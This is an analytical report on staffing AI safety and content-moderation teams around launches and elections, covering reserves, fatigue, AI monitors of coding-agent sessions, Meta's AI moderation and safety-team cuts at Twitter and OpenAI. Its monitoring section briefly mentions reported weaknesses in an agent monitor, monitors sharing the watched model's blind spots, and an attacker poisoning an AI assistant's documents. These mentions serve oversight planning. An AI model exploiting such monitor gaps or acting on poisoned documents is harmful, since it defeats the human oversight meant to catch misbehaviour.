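If the busy period after a launch lasts three weeks, only the biologist is worth bringing in on launch day. The reviewer would be useful if training began a month earlier, when colleagues had time to teach. Brooks's law is therefore mostly an argument against hiring late, and it doesn't weaken the case for preparing before a known peak. A lab that launches every few weeks will have trouble finding quiet weeks for training.

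Brooks himself called the law a gross oversimplification, and it fits some kinds of safety work much better than others. Reviewers who judge unrelated posts hardly need to talk to each other, so a manager can give half the queue to new people. An incident such as OpenAI's in July is harder to divide, because a message found on one server can change the meaning of an alert from another. Each extra investigator has to be briefed on the whole incident by someone who is busy investigating it. One person with a missing skill, or with permission to stop the model, may still help immediately.

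### Where the extra people could come from

Contractors suit jobs with short training and clear rules, such as reviewing election posts. They are a poor choice for incidents involving an unreleased model, because each additional person with access could leak it. Contractors also leave with what they have learned, so the lab may have to pay for the same training again before the next peak.

Researchers at the lab are probably the best reserve for judging misbehaviour, because they already have access, know how its models behave and could start the same day. But their research would stop, including work on the tests and safeguards that the next launch will need. They may also not know how incident response works, but a lab can teach that with a few drills a year.

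Outside evaluators are skilled and independent, but there are very few of them. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money to grow, but couldn't find enough people. This is one employer's experience, and METR may set a high bar. Still, if salaries this high don't attract enough people in ordinary times, a lab can't expect to hire evaluators in the two weeks before a launch.

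Demand for evaluators also tends to rise everywhere at once. 金融界 reports that governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help. Suppose five labs share a reserve team big enough for one of them, and each needs it in six weeks of the year. If those weeks fall at random, two or more labs will need the team in about one week in ten, which may be tolerable. But all five might need it in the week of a US election or a major cyberattack.

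Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by working to their own timetable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies rather than single models, using their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of following public releases. Assessments like this spread the work over the year and can reveal a danger before any launch, but they can't replace a test of the finished model, which might appear a week after the assessment ends.

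New laws could worsen the shortage before they ease it. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there aren't enough qualified people for a system this demanding, and that training them may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Many of the new auditors would presumably come from the small group that already staffs the labs' safety teams. Members of Congress Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a federal bill with a transition period in which the government would do part of the auditing while the profession grows.

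### Reserves agreed in advance

A lab could also recruit a reserve of former employees, academics and staff from other departments before it needs them. They would sign confidentiality agreements, get working accounts and practise with the team, then return to their usual jobs until the lab called them. Training 20 people for two paid days each a quarter would take 160 working days a year, which is less than one full-time post. The lab would have to pay them more when it called them up, and some would be unavailable.

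The usual alternative is to find people once the crisis has begun. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, cite research from Chatham House, a British think tank, on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In all three, the networks of responders formed during the crisis. Improvised networks can evidently work, but the harm continues while the right people find each other. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and to check which labs, suppliers and foreign regulators they could call on. Both steps cost little compared with keeping people on standby.

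The paper also tries to measure how much a government could improvise. Its researchers listed 65 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model that someone has already deployed, and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. They judged that 12 of the 13 would generally need preparation. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the response depended on as many as 12 of the 13 at once, so a single gap could make it fail. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two for each capability, and describe the numbers as illustrative. The point about gaps still applies to labs, because adding an eleventh investigator to a reserve doesn't make up for having nobody who can withdraw a model.

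### How long people can keep going

A lab that can't find extra people can ask its existing staff to work longer, which adds capacity immediately but makes mistakes more likely. In a randomised trial published in 2004, Landrigan and colleagues found that junior doctors in intensive care made 36% more serious errors when their schedule included shifts of 24 hours or more than when their shifts were shorter. In a larger trial in 2020, at six children's intensive care units, doctors made more serious errors on the shorter shifts. But each doctor on those shifts also had more patients, an average of 8.8 instead of 6.7, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the difference in errors was no longer clear. Shorter shifts may not help if each person then has to handle more cases.

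Neither trial involved people who judge alerts at a computer. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) lists a shortage of skilled staff among the things that limit how well power grids, hospitals and similar services can respond to failures involving AI. It also describes alert fatigue, in which people who have seen too many warnings stop giving each one proper attention, but as part of a scenario, not as a measured effect.

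The material that content reviewers see can harm them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. In Kenya, a doctor diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to court documents reported in 2024. They were all suing the company, so the figure doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators. But these cases are reason enough for a lab to limit the extra hours its reviewers spend on violent or sexual material, even in a launch week.

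### What AI monitors change

AI monitors can review far more than any human team. In March 2026, OpenAI described using its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to check employees' sessions with coding agents, which are models that write and run code with little supervision. The monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts for people to review, many because of deliberate red-teaming, and none reached the highest level of severity.

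At one minute each, reading just 10 million sessions would take 93 people a year. Judging 1,000 alerts at half an hour each takes 500 hours, less than a third of one person's year. On those assumptions, a monitor lets a few people cover far more sessions than they could read themselves. But these figures don't account for what the monitor missed, and *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports several previously unknown weaknesses in the system as it stood in July.

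The monitor reduces the peak workload for people but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each alert takes a person half an hour, and each person works 40 hours a week.

| Week | Sessions | Share that sets off an alert | Alerts | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | 0.6 |
| Launch of a model that behaves like the last one | 3 million | 1 in 20,000 | 150 | 1.9 |
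| Launch of a model that behaves differently | 3 million | 1 in 2,000 | 1,500 | 19 |

Reading three times as many sessions takes three times as much computing power, which the lab can switch over from other work within hours. In the middle row, the lab also needs one or two more reviewers, whom it could borrow from research. The last row is the dangerous one, because a capability jump can change how often a model does something odd, and the lab may not learn the new rate until people have started using the model. It would then need 19 people who can judge misbehaviour, more than half as many as METR employs.

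A lab in that position could raise the monitor's alert threshold until its reviewers could keep up. This is sometimes sensible, since most of the extra alerts may be trivial, but it also hides the shortage. Managers can tell from a long queue that the team is too small, but sessions that never set off an alert don't add to the queue. To guard against this, the lab could have people read a random sample of sessions just below the threshold each week.

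The other option is to have software judge the alerts too. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. Probes check a model's internal activity for warning signs, and a second model reviews what happened, followed by an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. If these layers correctly dismissed nine of every ten alerts, two reviewers would be needed instead of the 19 in the table.

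Whether AI can be trusted with that judgement is less certain than whether it can read. In November 2026 METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks differ from judging an alert, but software can't automatically check the answers to any of the three. Checkable answers have driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The weakness may not last, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who ran the tests, titled their paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

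Some decisions to stop a model need no judgement. For example, OpenAI's systems automatically halt research work when a model reaches the internet. Unclear cases need someone who understands the work and has permission to decide whether to stop it. If one alert in ten is real and every alert stops the work, the middle row of the table implies 135 mistaken halts a week, and staff would soon look for ways to switch the system off.

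That person may also trust the software too much. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker corrupts the documents that an electricity company's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe step, and a rushed operator, tired of alerts, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. A reviewer woken at 3 a.m. could accept a monitor's summary in the same way. A monitor from the same family as the model it watches might also make the same mistakes as that model. A lab could test for both problems by occasionally giving reviewers a wrong summary and seeing whether they notice.

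### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta has gone further than the labs in replacing reviewers with AI. In March 2026 it announced "more advanced AI systems" for moderating its apps. By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The 90% in that title refers to workload, not staff. Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review workload for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

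The distinction matters because the cases left for people are usually the slow ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 cases take 30 seconds each and the other ten take ten minutes each. Automating the 90 easy cases removes 90% of the decisions but only 31% of the working time. If a company then cut its reviewers by half, each remaining reviewer would have more work than before.

In November several unnamed employees told the *Guardian* that something like this had happened. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees said the AI handles nuance badly, especially in languages other than English, and often removes posts that should stay up. One pointed out that automated systems make mistakes faster, and so on a larger scale, according to *Meta Employees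 Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

In a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta rejected claims of political bias and said that users can appeal. It also said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. The company's figures and the employees' complaints could both be accurate. If Meta means 13% fewer mistakes per decision, a system that makes 15% more decisions produces about as many mistakes as people did. The system's mistakes are also likely to cluster. If it misclassifies a protest slogan, it can remove every post containing that slogan within minutes, whereas 1,000 reviewers misread different posts, and some of them disagree and ask a colleague.

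An average is also a poor guide to the weeks that matter most for staffing. Elections and wars bring new slogans, rumours and sometimes new rules, which a system tested on ordinary content may not recognise. Monitoring groups reported surges in restrictions on Facebook and Instagram accounts around major political events in Brazil, Turkey, the EU and the US, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). One of the groups, Repro Uncensored, recorded 210 account takedowns in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The count depends on which cases reach the group, and it doesn't show how many takedowns were mistaken or how many were made by AI.

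Cutting reviewers also removes the people a company would borrow for its next surge. The Integrity Institute's advice to move staff from anti-spam work or from other countries works only if those teams still exist. One Meta employee told the *Guardian* that several times recently they had taken a problem to a particular moderation team and found that the whole team was gone. If a lab made the same cuts, its monitor could correctly flag a serious case in launch week and send it to a team that no longer exists.

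## What happens to safety teams after the event

Safety staff are easiest to cut just after they have done their job well. When an election passes quietly, managers can see what the extra staff cost but not what would have happened without them, and reporters have stopped asking about preparations. Thein's observation that layoffs frequently follow election build-ups is consistent with this. A slow campaign of misuse can outlast the event that started it, so a company that cuts safety staff when attention fades may do so while the danger remains.

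News coverage tends to lump together four kinds of change. In a layoff, a company cuts jobs, usually to save money. In a reorganisation, it moves people or tasks between teams, and the number of people may stay the same. In a dismissal, it removes a particular person for something it says they did. In a resignation, the employee chooses to leave. The table lists well-known cases since 2020.

| Date | Company and team | Kind of change | What happened | Nearby events |
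|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Facebook, civic integrity | reorganisation | Facebook moves the staff to other teams | between the US election and the Capitol riot |
| November 4, 2022 | Twitter, whole company | layoff | half of all employees go, and about 15% of the moderation team | four days before the US midterms |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | resignations, then reorganisation | both leaders leave and OpenAI spreads the work across the company | days after the launch of GPT-4o |
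| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | resignation and reorganisation | its senior adviser leaves and the rest join other teams | about two weeks before the US presidential election |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | reorganisation | seven employees move to other teams | none obvious |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, head of safety | departure in a reorganisation | an executive in charge of both research and safety takes over | before OpenAI knew of the Hugging Face break-in |
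| late July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | disputed | the *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI disbanded the team, which OpenAI denies | days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in |
| around October 1, 2026 | OpenAI, three researchers | dismissals | OpenAI cites a breach of trust | about a month before the US midterms |

### How well the cases fit the worry

The best example is Facebook's civic integrity team, led by Chakrabarti, who described the company's 2018 war room. Facebook broke up the team after the 2020 vote but before the January 6 Capitol riot. The company said it had merged the team into a larger one, but it no longer had a separate group responsible for elections while Donald Trump was still disputing the result.

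Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, and fired half of its employees eight days later, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023). This was four days before the US midterm elections on November 8, so Twitter doesn't appear to have been winding down finished election work. Two more rounds of layoffs followed on November 15 and 19.

None of the three OpenAI teams that closed between May 2024 and February 2026 existed to handle a particular event. The Superalignment team worked on preventing long-term disasters from advanced AI. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI said it was redistributing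 the team's work (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*).

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the Mission Alignment team promoted the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Closing these teams may have weakened OpenAI's long-term planning, but it probably had little effect on how fast staff answered alerts.

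The Preparedness team is more relevant because it assessed models for catastrophic risks, which has to happen before launches. The disagreement about what happened to it is narrower than the headlines suggest. According to Constantin, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on biological and cyber risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The important question for staffing is whether somebody still combines what the separate groups know. The staff who answered OpenAI's alert on June 27 erred partly because they lacked information that another team had seen in May.

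OpenAI's reorganisation also seems to have begun too early to be a reaction to the break-in. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported the departure on July 11, nine days before OpenAI connected its models to Hugging Face.

Work can still disappear through repeated handovers, even if nobody loses a job. When Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI Readiness, resigned, he told colleagues that some of the team's projects would go to the Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building. OpenAI closed that team in early 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that he had left by mid-August, as had the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of AI safety teams. It isn't public who, if anyone, still works on Brundage's projects.

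The people who resigned mostly gave reasons unrelated to an event ending. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage objected to limits on what he could publish and expected people to take his warnings more seriously if he worked outside the industry. It also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, suspected safety researchers were leaving because they thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. In 2026, Robinson complained that launches came too often, which is nearly the opposite of attention fading after a launch.

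Firing Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni hardly changed the size of OpenAI's safety staff. OpenAI announced on October 9 that it had "parted ways" with them the week before, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company said that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the decision wasn't about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

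OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The three researchers fear that their colleagues will now speak less freely about safety. If staff also become wary of outside investigators, those investigators will learn less about the next incident, whatever the real reason for the firings.

### What happened at Twitter after the cuts

The best public figures on both staffing and what followed are for Twitter, which Musk renamed X in 2023. They exist because eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, used its legal powers to demand them. The table's figures come from eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024).

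| Measure | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Median response to a report about a tweet | 10 hours | 12 hours | +20% |
| Median response to a report about a direct message | 16 hours | 28 hours | +75% |

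The staff numbers are for October 27, 2022, and May 31, 2023. The response times cover reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the purchase and the seven months after it. Delays matter more for direct messages because Twitter had no software to detect hate in them and relied entirely on users' reports.

eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said that the cuts "coincided with" slower responses, according to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. That wording is suitably careful, because the workload grew at the same time. X's figures for Australia work out at about 3,100 reports of hateful conduct a day before the purchase and 3,800 after it, a rise of 23%. The total number of moderators fell by 13%. If reports rose as much in other countries, each moderator had about 42% more to handle, and more of that increase came from extra reports than from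 missing moderators.

A 42% heavier load could have lengthened the wait much more, since a 15% rise in alerts made the mean wait six times as long in the invented team of six. Twitter's moderators may have had spare time before the cuts, or they may have kept up by giving each report less thought. They upheld 0.75% of Australian reports, down from 0.86%, which could be a sign of haste, though eSafety saw no significant difference in how Twitter treated reports. The median also doesn't show the longest waits, which may include some of the hardest cases.

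### Hate speech after the takeover

In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) studied what users posted between January 2022 and June 2023. They collected English posts containing slurs from five random five-minute periods a day, then used software to discard those unlikely to be hateful. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly harmful.

The estimated weekly number of hateful posts rose by about 50%, from 2,179 before the purchase to 3,246 after it, while posts in general rose by 8%. The hateful share of all posts therefore rose by about 38%. The biggest spike, in April 2023, coincided with a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman, but the number of hateful posts still rose by 44% when the worst week is left out. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, though it is hard to say how unusual that is because the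 paper gives the rise in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in one place and 24% in another.

The increase began just before Musk bought the company, so staff cuts can't have started it. They might have helped sustain it, but Hickey and colleagues say they can't use their data to attribute the rise to any particular policy or event. The study is also limited to English, and three slurs account for the vast majority of the hateful posts. X cut off the researchers' access to its data partway through, leaving them with smaller samples of ordinary posts for the later months.

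Earlier studies covered shorter periods. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed users who had posted hateful tweets and found that their hate speech increased between the month before the purchase and the month after. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024) tracked 32 slurs over a similar period. Two months of data can't distinguish a lasting change from a brief burst of people testing the new owner's limits. The study of Twitter's advertising policy found that banned adverts for adult content also became more common around the time of the layoffs.

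A simulation helps test whether losing moderators could explain the rise in hate. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from all those posted on September 21, 2022, five weeks before the purchase, and asked trained native speakers to label them. They modelled a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful and popular they seem, and moderators review them from the top. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across six languages.

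Since moderators in the model deal with the worst tweets first, losing 13% of the moderators should reduce the benefit of moderation by at most about 13%, or three percentage points. Users' exposure would then rise from 75.5% of its unmoderated level to about 79%, an increase of roughly 4%. The comparison is loose, because one study estimates exposure in several languages and the other counts English posts, but 4% is far below 50%.

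Other changes could account for more of the gap. The simulation doesn't include the loss of engineers, or users who post more hate because they expect no punishment. X also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts, a figure that apparently covers only Australia, and didn't monitor them more closely than other accounts. Of these, 194 had been banned for hateful conduct. More moderators wouldn't have kept those users off the platform, because management had decided to let them back.

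Twitter's enforcement was already weak before the purchase. Tonneau and colleagues cite a study of English tweets from 2020, which found that Twitter had removed only 3.6% of hateful ones after a month. In their own sample, 80% of hateful tweets were still online after five months, but more than three-quarters of that time fell after the purchase, so Twitter's old management isn't responsible for the whole figure.

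### Did the end of the event cause the cuts?

Most cases have a more obvious explanation. Twitter had a new owner who wanted lower costs and fewer restrictions on speech. OpenAI was preparing to go public in 2026, and it also replaced senior people outside safety, including its head of revenue. In 2024, the teams were closed after the resignations.

Dates alone prove little, because large AI labs have so many events. If *n* events fall at random in a year, the chance that a randomly chosen date comes within *k* weeks after at least one of them is

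1 − exp(−*nk*/52).

OpenAI had at least six notable events in 2026, counting four major releases, the July break-in and the midterms. With *n* = 6 and *k* = 8, about 60% of reorganisations would look like post-event cuts even if their timing were coincidental.

The list is also a biased sample. Reporters follow OpenAI closely, and they write about teams that shut down rather than teams that don't change or that return to normal size after a launch. Attention can also lead companies to add safety staff. xAI advertised safety jobs after the Grok scandal, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the break-in.

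A fairer test would compare safety staff with everybody else at the same company. Let *S*₀ and *S*₁ be the number of safety staff before and after a given period, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ the number of all employees. The ratio

*D* = (*S*₁/*S*₀) / (*C*₁/*C*₀)

is below 1 if the company cut its safety staff more deeply than its workforce as a whole. Musk's first round of layoffs left Twitter with half of its employees. Using that figure for the whole company, *D* is about 0.95 for the moderators it employed directly and 0.39 for its safety engineers. Moderators therefore fared about as well as other employees, and engineers much worse. But many more people left in the following weeks. If Twitter ended up with only a quarter of its employees, *D* would be 1.9 for moderators and 0.79 for engineers.

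To find out whether labs cut safety staff after events, a researcher would need monthly headcounts for each kind of safety work at several labs. The researcher would have to choose the events before seeing the headcounts, to avoid picking only those that were followed by cuts, and then compare *D* in the months after an event with *D* in ordinary months. Showing that a cut came too early would also require incident records. If staffing returned to normal in week four but serious incidents did not return to their normal level until week ten, the lab was understaffed for six weeks.

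Counting closed teams would take too long to show whether closures are more common after an event. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of closing in an ordinary half-year and a 10% chance in the half-year after an event. A study would need about 430 team half-years of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Nine companies with five safety teams each supply 90 team half-years of data a year, so the study would take almost ten years. Monthly headcounts should give an answer sooner because they also show partial cuts.

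### Minimum staffing, reviews and board approval

Even without proof of a general pattern, a lab could guard against cutting safety staff too early by publishing a minimum staffing level and promising to explain any breach. But a lab could meet a simple headcount minimum and still make harmful cuts. Twitter could have kept a promise to retain at least 70% of its trust and safety staff while making the same cuts, which removed four-fifths of its trust and safety engineers.

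It would be better to define the minimum by which staff can be reached, and how quickly. A lab might promise that an engineer, a specialist in biological weapons and someone with the authority to withdraw a model will all be reachable within 30 minutes at any hour. It could then reorganise its teams freely as long as it kept that promise. Attackers would learn little from a published minimum, since it would be the same all year and wouldn't help them choose when to attack.

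The right minimum may be higher than a company's current staffing. In Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, Twitter's reported staffing failed to prevent three-quarters of the exposure to hate. They estimate that preventing 80% of that exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Somebody also has to check that a company keeps to its minimum. eSafety found that X did not fully comply with its request for information, even though the law required X to answer.

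Holding a review before any surge ends takes less staff time. The extra staff would stay by default until a named manager confirmed that serious alerts were back to their usual level, the team had cleared its backlog, and each unfinished task had a new owner. Keeping two temporary reviewers for four more weeks would take eight person-weeks. Facebook's experience with Stop the Steal suggests that someone should also check for dangers that develop more slowly. Such a review might have helped Facebook, but it wouldn't have applied to Twitter's layoffs or the closing of OpenAI's research teams, because neither ended a surge.

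Requiring the board of directors to approve cuts would cover more of the cases, but it works only if the board is independent of the people who want the cuts. Musk became Twitter's only director when he bought the company, so he alone would have decided whether to approve his own cuts. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a Safety and Security Committee within weeks of the end of Superalignment and said he would lead it. He left the committee that September, but if he had stayed, he would have helped judge his own decisions about safety staff.

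When someone resigns, a board can require managers to name a successor within a month and to list who is taking over each project. Dismissals are harder to oversee, because managers sometimes have to act quickly and can't always explain their reasons in public. An independent director could examine the evidence afterwards and check whether the employee had been raising concerns or talking to investigators.

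Approval rules could also discourage hiring. A manager who needs the board's permission to shrink a team has a reason not to enlarge it before a launch. A lab could avoid this by exempting temporary posts that have an agreed end date and a review before that date.
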